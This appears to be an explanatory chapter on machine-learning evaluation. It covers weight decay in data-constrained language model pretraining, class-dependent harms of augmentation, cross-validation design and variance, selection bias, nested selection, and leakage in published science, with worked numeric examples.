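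The best weight decay also depended on whether a model is used alone or averaged with others. Averaging the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models gave an estimated limit of 3.34, which fell to 3.27 when each model trained for longer with less weight decay. Averaging already reduces variance, which may be why each model needs less weight decay.

Strong weight decay has a cost, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, tried to separate from its benefit. In their simplest formula, repetition adds this term to the loss:

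$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their fitted measure of how badly the training method overfits by about 70%. With a single pass over the data, however, the stronger setting had a higher loss at every computing budget. With 250 million distinct tokens, their formula predicted that the stronger setting would achieve a lower loss than the weaker one beyond about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. In a check at roughly three times that budget, the stronger setting reached a perplexity of 20.34, against 23.13 for the weaker one (lower is better). Both settings used the same learning rate, so the comparison may not show either at its best.

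Poor regularisation can also distort comparisons between methods. Earlier studies found that models trained to fill in randomly hidden words coped better with repeated data than ordinary language models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this at the usual weight decay, where the fill-in model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. After tuning, the ordinary model reached 3.42 with strong weight decay, and the fill-in model reached 3.48 at the same weight decay, so most of the fill-in model's apparent advantage came from giving the ordinary model too little regularisation.

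Hiding words still helped a little as a form of augmentation. Xu and colleagues added a second loss to ordinary training, which measures how well the model predicts the next token when some of the earlier tokens are hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that at somewhat larger data sizes the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, but each training step requires running the model twice.

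Very high weight decay may partly make up for poorly chosen settings elsewhere, such as batch size, the number of text sequences used for each weight update. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and varied the batch size. The best loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 and 3.124 with batches of 512. With batches of 64, a weight decay of 0.3 was best from the first pass over the data to the twentieth. Smaller batches make each update noisier, and Min thinks this noise acts as a regulariser. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64, because the model fitted the training data more closely without predicting new text better.

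This doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, who had a fifth as much text for models of similar size. Min also found that tuning weight decay still mattered when data were scarcer or batches larger. The result does complicate Wilson's conclusion that noisy updates aren't necessary, which he bases on experiments in which networks generalised well without them. The noise can evidently still be useful when data repeat.

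### Choosing the strength

Engineers choose the strength of a penalty by the model's score on held-out data, usually trying values a constant factor apart, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They can't choose it by training loss, because a penalty never improves the fit to the training data, so a strength of zero would always score best. Copying a value from another project is risky. Kim and colleagues trace the customary value of 0.1 to a 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, and their own best values were 8 to 32 times higher.

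Tuning one setting while fixing the rest can also mislead, since the best weight decay depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of passes. Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time but kept revisiting the others, stopping only when no single increase or decrease gave a better model. This search finds a good combination near the starting point, though there may be a better one further away.

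### Gains on average and losses for some classes

A held-out score is usually an average, so the regularisation strength that maximises it can be a poor choice for some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with increasingly severe random cropping, averaging 20 runs at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

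Cropping can help some classes and hurt others because it sometimes changes the right answer. A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, but it is still labelled "car" in training. Balestriero and colleagues prove that a model which fits such mislabelled crops perfectly must be biased, and show that how much a picture can be cropped before its label becomes wrong depends on its class. More surprisingly, they find that weight decay and dropout, which use no knowledge of the pictures, also help some classes and hurt others.

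They also tested each of the 1,000 classes for evidence against an improvement. At the 99% confidence level, they found such evidence in 2.6% of classes for cropping and 15.3% for weight decay. Chance alone could account for about 1% of classes.

The harm can carry over to a new task. In one experiment, researchers froze the ImageNet network and trained only a new final layer to recognise 10,000 kinds of plants and animals. Accuracy on one kind fell from 70% to 30% when the original training used random crops. Someone who downloads the network with the best average score would have no warning of this drop.

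Later work lowered the estimate of the damage from cropping. ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several things and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the models using labels that allow several right answers. With these labels, the average drop for the 50 classes that cropping hurt most shrank from 5 percentage points to 1, and the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy for "barn spider". However, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, and the models still made a few confusions that made no sense, such as between bath towels and pillows.

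Their remedy follows from the car and the wheel. If a model calls wheels cars, the crops to change are those of cars. Balestriero and colleagues had instead stopped augmenting the classes that lost accuracy, which made matters worse. The results for ResNet-50 show the difference:

| Cropping policy | Average accuracy, all classes | Average accuracy, 50 most harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
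| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The adjusted policy recovers nearly half of what mild cropping would, with almost no loss of average accuracy. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) found that augmentation that blends pictures together also affects classes differently, and *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a method that narrowed the spread of class accuracies on five datasets. As a simple precaution, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the cases each model misses in a class and those it wrongly assigns to it.

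### Shortcuts that hold throughout the data

A penalty on the size of the weights cannot distinguish a real cause from a shortcut that works on every training example. Suppose the right answer always equals feature a, and a second feature b equals 2a throughout the training data. Any weights with w_a + 2w_b = 1 then fit perfectly. A small squared penalty (ridge) selects w_a = 0.2 and w_b = 0.4, so b supplies 80% of the prediction. A small absolute penalty (lasso) selects w_a = 0 and w_b = 0.5, so the model ignores the real cause. If b is always zero in use, the ridge model's predictions are a fifth of what they should be, and the lasso model's are all zero.

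Both penalties put more weight on b only because its values are larger. If the features were on a common scale, ridge would split the prediction equally between them, so half of it would still depend on the shortcut. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks both weights in the same proportion. Choosing the strength by held-out score doesn't help either, because b equals 2a in the held-out data too.

Data augmentation can break a shortcut because it adds information that the training data lack. Moving each star and moon to a random place in its picture would have made position useless as a clue. But someone has to suspect the shortcut first, and careless augmentation can strengthen one. Academic gowns often appear in photographs with mortarboards, the flat caps worn at graduations. A crop of a photograph labelled "academic gown" may keep only the cap, so the network learns to give that label to a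 mortarboard alone.

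## Running cross-validation and reading its result

A separate validation set for choosing a penalty strength or other settings is hard to justify when data are scarce. An analyst who sets aside 20 of 100 cases loses a fifth of the training data and gets a score based on only 20 cases. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and scoring, but never scores a model on cases used to train it. It requires fitting the model many times, so people use it mostly on small and medium-sized data sets. Developers who can train a large neural network only once use a single validation set instead.

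### K-fold cross-validation step by step

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into K groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Leave out one fold, fit the model from scratch on the others, and record its loss on each case in the fold left out.
3. Do the same for every other fold, so that each case has exactly one held-out loss.
4. Average the held-out losses. The average is the cross-validation score.
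5. Fit the model once more on all the cases. This is the model to use.

Suppose the data are the six numbers 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12, and the "model" predicts the average of its training data. With three folds and squared error, the calculation is:

| Fold left out | Average of the other four numbers | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 7 | 25 and 1 |
| 3 and 9 | 6 | 9 and 9 |
| 4 and 12 | 5 | 1 and 49 |

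The score is 15.7. The final model predicts 6, the average of all six numbers, and its training error is only 12.3. A different shuffle that paired 2 with 12 and 4 with 6 would have given a score of 13.2, so any score depends partly on how the data happened to be split.

When the cases belong to classes, analysts usually stratify, giving every fold about the same mix of classes. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) describes a drug-discovery data set of 100 compounds, split into three folds without stratifying, where one fold had 29 compounds of one class and only one of the other. The models were compared by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. On that fold, one method scored 0.62 and another 0.97, entirely because they ranked that one compound differently. Stratifying would have put three or four of the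 rarer class's ten compounds in each fold.

Random folds also assume independent cases. Two scans of the same patient, for example, belong in the same fold.

### Choosing a design

K-fold is one of several ways to split the data. The main alternatives differ in how many models they require and how much data each model is trained on.

| Design | Models to fit | Share of cases each model trains on |
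|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5 | 80% |
| 10-fold, repeated 5 times with new shuffles | 50 | 90% |
| Leave-one-out (each case is its own fold) | One per case | All but one case |
| 10 independent random splits | 10 | Any share, often 80% |
| Bootstrap with 50 resamples | 50 | About 63% |

In the bootstrap, the analyst draws as many cases as the data set contains, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear. The analyst then scores the model on the cases that were not drawn.

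Training on fewer cases usually makes a model worse, so these scores tend to overstate the error of the final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classifier with 100 cases and 20 features. The average 10-fold score was 30.4%, while models fitted to all 100 cases had an average error of 28.7%. The bias is larger with fewer folds, and larger still with the bootstrap. A common correction for the bootstrap, the .632 rule, adds 0.632 times the held-out error to 0.368 times the training error. This can overcorrect badly. The two-line memorising model, which has zero training error and gets half of all new cases wrong, would get an estimated error of 31.6%.

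The designs also differ in variance, which is how much the score would change with another sample and another shuffle. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) starts from the fact that each case affects the score in two ways, through its own held-out loss and through the models it helps to train. The design sets the weight each case has in both roles. In K-fold, every case has the same weights, because each is scored once and helps to train K − 1 models. With independent random splits, the weights vary by chance. After ten splits that each hold out 20% of the data, about one case in nine has never been held out, while others have been held out several times.

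An average of independent quantities varies least when all have equal weight, so uneven weights add variance. If each model trains on a share p of the n cases, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma}{n} \;+\; Q \;+\; \text{smaller terms}$$

Here σ²_V is the variance of a case's effect through its own loss, σ²_T the variance of its effect through training, and γ the covariance between the two effects. Q is the cost of uneven weights. It is zero for K-fold, and for S independent random splits it is

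$$Q=\frac{1}{nS}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\,\sigma_V^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\sigma_T^2-2\gamma\right)$$

If differences between training sets have a negligible effect on the model's errors, averaging ten random 80/20 splits gives an error estimate with 40% more variance than 5-fold cross-validation, even though it requires twice as many fits. With 100 splits, the variance is still 4% higher.

K-fold therefore has the lowest first-order variance, the part of the variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. O'Connell and Speiser prove this under the following conditions.

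- The cases are independent draws from one source, and the splits do not depend on their values.
- The fitting method ignores the order of the cases.
- The designs under comparison train on the same share of the data, with training sets of equal size, and never score a case with a model trained on it. (The bootstrap has a similar cost of uneven weights, but needs a further assumption because its training sets vary in size.)
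- The held-out losses have finite variance, and the score averages them over single cases.
- Joint effects of two or more cases, beyond what each contributes alone, add variance that shrinks faster than 1/n.

### Repetition and leave-one-out

Repeating K-fold with new shuffles and averaging the scores reduces the variance due to shuffling, but not the variance due to the choice of sample. O'Connell and Speiser show that with R repetitions the total variance is the sampling variance plus 1/R times the shuffling variance of a single run. Repetition is therefore useful when different shuffles give noticeably different scores, as with the six numbers. But the spread between repetitions is not a margin of error, because it leaves out the sampling variance. If an analyst with 90 cases averaged a thousand repetitions, another thousand would give almost the same average, but both averages would still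 depend on which 90 cases were in the sample.

O'Connell and Speiser reject a common reason for avoiding leave-one-out, that its nearly identical training sets give it high variance. In their analysis, the first-order variance of K-fold doesn't depend on K, provided each fit depends only on its own training set and the effects of individual cases stabilise as data accumulate. These conditions aren't both met if a ridge penalty is fixed in proportion to the full sample size, because the penalty then has more effect on smaller training sets. At the next order, leave-one-out has the lowest variance in the K-fold family if the sampling variance doesn't rise as training sets grow. In a simulation with 250 cases, the variance fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out, but they tested only a smoother that averages over nearby cases and is known to meet the main condition.

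Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, give an example in which leave-one-out fails. The labels are coin tosses, and the model always predicts whichever label was more common in its training data, so its true error is 50%. Suppose a sample of 100 has 50 ones and 50 zeros. Leaving out a one makes zeros the majority, so the model predicts zero for the missing case and is wrong. It is wrong about every other case for the same reason, so the leave-one-out error is 100%. Such a tie occurs in about 8% of samples. By their formula, the leave-one-out score is typically off by 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for ten folds and 7 for five. A score from 100 fresh cases would typically be off by 5.

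In this example, one case matters only when the others are almost tied. This breaks the theorem's condition on joint effects, so the example does not contradict the theorem. An analyst can't easily check that condition for a complicated model, and a method that can flip between very different answers may well violate it.

Nachum and colleagues also give an example that favours leave-one-out. A model has to learn a rule in modular arithmetic with unknown coefficients. It nearly always finds the exact rule if it has slightly more training cases than there are coefficients. If it has fewer, it has to guess among many rules that fit, nearly all of which are wrong on most inputs. With 95 coefficients and 100 cases, the final model is almost certainly perfect, and so are the leave-one-out models, which train on 99 cases. The 10-fold models train on only 90 and fail. Nachum and colleagues conclude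 that no number of folds is best for every method.

Five or ten folds are a reasonable default when fitting is slow. Leave-one-out is a good option for stable methods that are quick to fit. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, it takes only one fit, because each held-out error equals the error on that case from the full fit divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. For the six numbers, hᵢ is 1/6, so every error grows by a fifth and the leave-one-out score is 17.8.

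The AUC needs separate treatment because it compares positive cases with negative ones, and K-fold compares only pairs in the same fold. With 20 positive cases, 80 negative ones and ten stratified folds, it uses 160 of the 1,600 possible pairs, and leave-one-out uses none. More folds give each model more training data but compare fewer pairs, so a moderate number can be best. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, five folds gave lower variance than ten. They recommend dividing each class into K folds and fitting a model for every combination of one positive and one negative fold, which covers every pair but requires fitting K² models.

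### What the score estimates

A cross-validation score comes from K models, each fitted to part of the data. The final model itself is never scored. The score could estimate the final model's error on new cases from the same source, which is the natural way to read it, or the average error of the models that the same method would produce from other samples of the same size.

Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary least squares, the cross-validation score estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is normal with constant variance, and that the loss is squared error.

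The error of the fitted model depends on how far its weights are from the true ones. Adding a linear function of the features, such as three times the first feature, to every answer in the data leaves all the held-out errors unchanged, because each of the K fits absorbs the addition exactly. The cross-validation score therefore depends only on the residuals, the part of the answers left over after fitting all the data. A classical result for this setting is that, for given features, the fitted weights and the residuals are statistically independent. So the score carries no information about whether the noise in this sample pushed the weights closer to the true ones or further away.

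If a colleague measured new answers for the same 100 cases and cross-validated on those, the colleague's score would estimate the first model's error just as well as the first analyst's own score. The difference between a particular model's error and the average error is often modest. With 100 cases, 20 independent standard normal features and noise variance 1, the average expected error is 1.25, and the errors of individual models vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The difference becomes negligible as the number of cases grows and the number of features stays fixed.

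The proof doesn't cover other methods, but Bates and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations. For logistic regression, a linear method for predicting classes, the correlation between the score and the error of the fitted model was small but positive. With regularisation, the score was weakly correlated with that error.

The average is the right quantity for choosing between methods, but approving one particular model requires testing it on cases that played no part in fitting it. A single train-test split provides such cases only if the analyst keeps the model that was tested. Refitting the model on all the data afterwards usually improves it, but the test score applies only to the earlier version.

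### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Analysts often estimate the standard error of a cross-validation score by dividing the standard deviation of the n held-out losses by √n. A 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the score. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, which they are not. Cases in the same fold are scored by the same model, and cases in different folds are scored by models that share most of their training data. For any two cases in different folds, each also helped to train the model that scored the other.

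Let a₁ be the variance of one held-out loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{a_1}{n}+\frac{n/K-1}{n}\,a_2+\frac{n-n/K}{n}\,a_3$$

The usual interval uses only the first term. With 90 cases and ten folds, the omitted terms are (8a₂ + 81a₃)/90, so even tiny covariances add up.

Bates and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. They fitted a logistic regression with an absolute-value (L1) penalty of fixed strength. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The actual variance of the score was about 2.65 times the usual estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. An average correlation of just under 0.02 between held-out losses is enough to increase the variance that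 much.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation result is unbiased for every source of data if it uses only the held-out losses from a single run. This is because a disturbance shared by all the losses moves their average without changing their spread, so a single run can't reveal it. An estimator can still be useful if it has a small bias, relies on further assumptions or uses additional model fits.

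Bates and colleagues chose additional fits. Their method, nested cross-validation, measures how wrong cross-validation is on parts of the data:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds.
2. Fit a model to all the remaining folds and find its average loss on the fold set aside.
3. Record the squared difference between the two results.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random shuffles, and average the squared differences.

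This average overstates cross-validation's error, because the held-out fold is small and its average loss is noisy. The ordinary variance formula is valid for that noise, since the model was not fitted to the cases in that fold. Subtracting this variance leaves an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation, from which the analyst computes an interval for the error of the particular model that was fitted.

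With 90 cases and 1,000 features, the usual intervals missed 28% of the time and the nested ones 13%. With 200 cases, the figures were 21% and 8%. The nested intervals were about one and a half times as wide. On real data about crime rates, with samples of only 50 communities, the nested intervals still missed 14% of the time, compared with 24% for the usual ones, and were nearly three times as wide. The nested method needed about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. This took ten seconds for the simulated example but would be infeasible for most neural networks.

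Bates and colleagues expect the usual interval to do better with more cases per feature and with stronger regularisation, although even for a linear model with ten cases per feature, it missed about one and a half times as often as it should. O'Connell and Speiser add that the missing terms vanish in large samples if the analyst scores the model by the same smooth loss that was minimised in fitting. This assurance doesn't apply when the analyst minimises one loss and reports another. In their simulation of one such mismatch, the missing terms made up 45% of the first-order variance. They also describe a method by Cai and colleagues (2025) that estimates the variance by repeating the entire procedure on randomly reweighted data. It includes the effect of refitting, but takes thousands of fits.

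### Comparing two models

The difference in error between two models is often easier to estimate than the error of either one, because a case that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The analyst therefore uses the same folds for both models and subtracts their losses case by case.

Suppose that, out of 200 cases, model A is wrong on 40 and model B on 30, and both are wrong on 25 of the same cases. B's error rate is five percentage points lower. Treating the two error rates as independent gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the difference. Calculating it from the case-by-case differences gives 2.2 points, because the 25 shared mistakes cancel out. The smaller figure does not account for the training data that the folds share, so it is probably somewhat too low. Methods for this are recent. Bates and colleagues left an extension of their nested method to such differences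 for future work, and O'Connell and Speiser cite a 2025 study by Bayle and colleagues on comparing two models.

A comparison over many data sets can produce a tiny p-value for a difference that hardly matters. Robinson and colleagues reanalysed a study that had used more than 1,300 laboratory assays, with three folds each, to test methods for predicting the effects of chemical compounds. The original study reported a p-value of about 0.0000002 for the claim that neural networks did better than support vector machines, an older method. Robinson and colleagues instead counted how often each method won. The results were compatible with neural networks winning on anywhere from 50% to 56% of assays, so someone who always chose them would have had the worse method nearly half the time. On assays with more than 1,000 test compounds, support vector machines won 62.5% of the comparisons.

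The original test also ranked differences by their raw size. In one small assay, the methods' average AUCs were 0.57 and 0.67, with very wide margins of error. In a large one, they were 0.900 and 0.929, with narrow margins. The test gave more weight to the first difference, although the second was about eight times as large relative to its uncertainty. Counting wins avoids this problem but still gives both assays equal weight.

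### The best score is too good

When an analyst compares many candidates, the best cross-validation score is too optimistic, as it was for the analyst who kept testing new variants on the same six points. This selection bias is easiest to see when all the candidates are useless.

Suppose 100 classifiers label cases by tossing coins, and an analyst scores all of them on the same 200 cases, half from each class. The classifiers get 100 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier gets about 118 right, an accuracy of 59%. The usual 95% interval around that figure runs from 52% to 66%, which excludes 50%, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the classifier does better than chance.

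The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates and, even more, on the number of cases:

| Useless candidates | Expected best accuracy, 200 cases | Expected best accuracy, 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4% | 51.7% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 52.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.5% | 53.6% |

These figures are for independent candidates. Ten neighbouring penalty strengths produce similar models that make mostly the same mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates the score much less. The selected model may also be a good choice, but the analyst can't report the score used to select it as an estimate of its error.

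### Nested selection

The remedy is to treat the choice as part of the fitting and cross-validate both together. This uses an inner and an outer loop, as in Bates and colleagues' method, but for a different purpose. With five folds in each loop, the analyst does the following:

1. Set aside one outer fold, which is 20% of the cases.
2. Run 5-fold cross-validation for every candidate on the other 80%, and pick the one with the best score.
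3. Refit that candidate on the whole 80% and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the results.
5. To get the final model, run the selection once more on all the cases and fit the winner to them.

In the coin-tossing example, the winner of step 2 looks better than chance on the 160 cases used to choose it. On the 40 cases in the outer fold, its predictions are still coin tosses, so its expected accuracy is 50%. The average over the outer folds is therefore also 50%, with chance variation of about 3.5 percentage points.

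This works only if the inner loop includes every choice that depends on the data. If an analyst uses all the cases to pick the ten most promising features before starting the loops, the outer folds have influenced the model.

With 100 candidates that need training, ordinary 5-fold selection takes 500 fits, plus one for the final model. Nested selection takes 2,505 fits for the score and another 501 for the final model, six times as many in total. It also trains the inner-loop models on only 64% of the cases, which may lead to a worse choice than the full data would. If the analyst also wants one of Bates and colleagues' intervals, the whole selection has to run inside each of the many fits that the interval requires. Bates and colleagues avoided this in their own simulations by fixing the penalty in advance.

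A different candidate may be selected in each of the five outer folds, because the score measures the procedure of selecting and fitting, not any one model. If the selections vary widely but the outer scores don't, the candidates are probably about equally good, and the analyst can use the simplest or the one that needs the least computation. When data are plentiful, a single untouched test set also removes the selection bias, with one extra evaluation.

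## Finding leakage, dependence and reuse of test data

Nested selection and an untouched test set stop the choice of a model from inflating its score. A correctly calculated held-out score can still be wrong if an earlier step used the held-out cases, if those cases are closely related to the training cases, or if a feature contains information that won't be available when the model is in use. An auditor can check for these problems in that order, starting with the raw data because they often arise before any model is fitted.

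Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types, which make a good checklist.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The analyst reports the error on the training data |
| Preprocessing before the split | The analyst copies cases of a rare class to balance the data, and copies of one case end up on both sides of the split |
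| Feature selection before the split | The analyst uses all the cases to pick the most promising genes |
| Duplicates | The same record is in the training and test data |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Temporal leakage | A forecasting model trains on later years and is tested on earlier ones |
| Related cases | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
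| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

The last type is leakage only in a loose sense, since the model receives no information it shouldn't have. But the score is still too good, because borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose.

### Steps that used the held-out cases

The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009) describes a simulation in which features are selected before cross-validation. The data have 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 features of pure noise, so every classifier has a true error of 50%. The analyst uses all 50 cases to find the 100 features most strongly correlated with the class, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier on those features. The average cross-validation error is 3%.

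With 50 cases, the correlation between a noise feature and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the 100 most strongly correlated with the class have correlations above about 0.33 or below about -0.33. These correlations arose by chance and would be useless for predicting new cases, but they help to predict the held-out cases because those are among the 50 used to calculate them.

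*K-fold cross-validation*, a page of Stanford University course notes that refers to the textbook, gives the same 3% error for a milder version with 200 people and 1,000 genes, of which the analyst keeps 20. That figure looks too low. By a rough calculation, 20 noise genes chosen this way would give an error of about 20%, still far below the true 50%. Choosing the features again within each fold's training data, as in nested selection, brings the estimate close to 50%.

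*10.5 A Case Study*, a section of an online textbook, describes a researcher who had 150 samples, about 10,000 predictors and a target of 80% accuracy. The best cross-validation accuracy was just under 60%, so the researcher picked the top 300 predictors before resampling. Using fewer predictors is a natural response to a disappointing score, but selecting them before resampling improves the score even if every predictor is noise.

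Preprocessing steps that ignore the labels can also bias the validation error. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised pre-processing* (2019) examines an analyst who keeps the features that vary most across all the data, including the validation cases, and then fits a linear regression. The validation error can be far from the true error, and can lead the analyst to choose a worse model. A likely reason is that an extreme value in a validation case makes its feature more likely to be kept. The discarded features then tend to have small values in the validation cases, so leaving them out increases the error less there than it would on new data.

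An auditor who has the code can test for this kind of leakage by shuffling the labels among the cases and rerunning the entire procedure, including every preparatory step. No method can predict shuffled labels better than chance, so an error rate clearly below chance level means that information is leaking. In the simulation, this test would give an error rate of about 3% instead of 50%. The test can't detect an illegitimate feature, because shuffling also breaks the link between that feature and the labels. It also misses duplicates, because two copies of a record usually end up with unrelated labels.

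### Related cases and the right way to split them

Suppose 100 patients have ten scans each, and a coin toss decided each patient's diagnosis. Nothing in the scans predicts the diagnosis, but a model may learn to recognise individual patients from their anatomy. If the analyst divides the scans into five random folds, almost every held-out scan has others from the same patient in the training data. A model that recognised every patient would then score nearly 100%, but it would score about 50% if each patient's scans were kept in one fold.

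Splitting by patient is right here because the model is meant for new patients. The choice of what to hold out is sometimes less obvious. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019) discusses models of students' marks. Leaving out single students estimates the error for new students at schools already in the data, while leaving out whole schools estimates it for students at new schools. A random split can mix the two estimates, in proportions that depend on how the data were sampled.

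Suppose marks vary between schools with a standard deviation of 5, and between students at one school with a standard deviation of 10. The training data contain 20 students from each of many schools. For a new student at one of these schools, predicting the school's average gives an expected squared error of 10² + 10²/20, which is 105. For a student at a new school, the best available prediction is the overall average, and the expected squared error is about 125. Both figures are correct, but a ministry that wants to use the model at new schools needs the second.

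Cases can also be related by place. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, followed common practice to map the biomass of central African forests. Validation on randomly chosen plots suggested that the model explained more than half of the variation in biomass. When they kept the validation plots away from the training plots, the model had almost no predictive power. Nearby plots have similar forests and environmental data, so a model can score well on a random split by matching each validation plot to its neighbours in the training data. This is legitimate if the map only has to fill small gaps between surveyed plots, and leaving out whole regions would then make the model look worse than it is.

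Splitting time-ordered data at random can also make a model look more accurate than it will be in use. Suppose a quantity changes each day by a random step with mean zero and variance 1. If an analyst leaves out single days at random, a model can estimate a missing day by averaging the day before and the day after, with an expected squared error of 0.5. In use, later values aren't available, so the best forecast is the latest value, which has an expected squared error of 1 for one day ahead and 7 for seven days ahead. In a forward-in-time split, the analyst trains the model on the past, tests it on what came next, then moves the dividing date forward and repeats. For a seven-day forecast, the test must use only what was known seven days before the day being forecast.

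| Use of the model | What to hold out together |
|---|---|
| New patients, schools or customers | All cases from the same patient, school or customer |
| New regions | Whole regions, with a buffer if neighbouring places are alike |
| Future dates | Everything after a cut-off date, with a gap if neighbouring dates are alike |
| New patients at future dates | Later cases from patients who are not in the training data |

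These splits only help if someone knows how the cases are related. Keevers notes that ordinary cross-validation can't detect dependence, and that the true structure may not be known in advance. An auditor can look for shared identifiers, near-identical records and long runs of similar values, but these checks can miss related cases, such as twins with different patient numbers. The auditor can also run both a random and a grouped split. If the grouped error is much higher, either related cases lowered the error on the random split or the groups differ so much that it is hard to predict a new one. Either way, the random split's score is the wrong estimate of performance on new groups.

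A forward split also assumes that the future will resemble the test period. Keevers gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from web searches. It reproduced official US figures in 2007 but got the timing and size of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012.

### Features that don't exist yet

The next check is to establish when the value of each feature becomes known. A prescription for blood-pressure drugs usually comes after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, so it usually isn't available when a model has to predict the condition in a new patient. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that used this feature, and add that the prediction is trivial if a patient is already known to take the drugs.

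No way of splitting the data exposes a feature that contains information from after the prediction, because the feature predicts the answer equally well in every fold. The auditor needs to know how and when the values were recorded. A column called "number of visits" may be harmless if it counts visits before the prediction, but it can leak the answer if staff updated it afterwards. Databases often store only the latest version of a record, so even a feature with an unsuspicious name may contain later corrections. The safest approach is to rebuild each training case from what the database held on the day of the prediction, if old versions still exist.

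When a data set has thousands of features, an auditor can start with those that best predict the outcome on their own, then refit the model without the suspicious ones. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed features need an explanation, although legitimate features can be just as important. This check can miss a leak spread over several features that each predict little on their own.

### Leakage in published science

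Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. In their 2023 paper, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews that all found leakage.

The total is weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole. The reviews are not a random sample, and 156 of the 648 affected papers come from one review of legal prediction. The share of papers affected also varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in the legal one. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they must have missed errors. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound, which seems right for the number of affected papers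 but doesn't give a rate.

A reanalysis by Kapoor and Narayanan shows how much leakage can change a conclusion. Political scientists had claimed that complex models such as random forests predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers on the subject and examined the 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split, and shared complete code and data. Four had leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models did better. If leakage had occurred in four of the 12 papers at random, the chance of it being those four would be 1 in 495.

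One of the four papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a data set with values already filled in, and one used features that were proxies for the outcome. Filling in a missing value means predicting it from other data. If those data include the outcome, the filled-in values in the test set can contain information about the outcome. After correction, the advantage of complex models vanished in three papers, and in the fourth the difference in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

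The leaks affected logistic regression too, but in this case the complex models gained more from them. Leakage is therefore especially dangerous in comparisons of a new flexible method with an old simple one, because the error can look like progress. The correction shows only that the published evidence for a large difference was unsound, not that the methods are equally good. Civil wars are rare, so the test data often contain too few of them to measure small differences between methods. In another of the 12 papers, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks, and a reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

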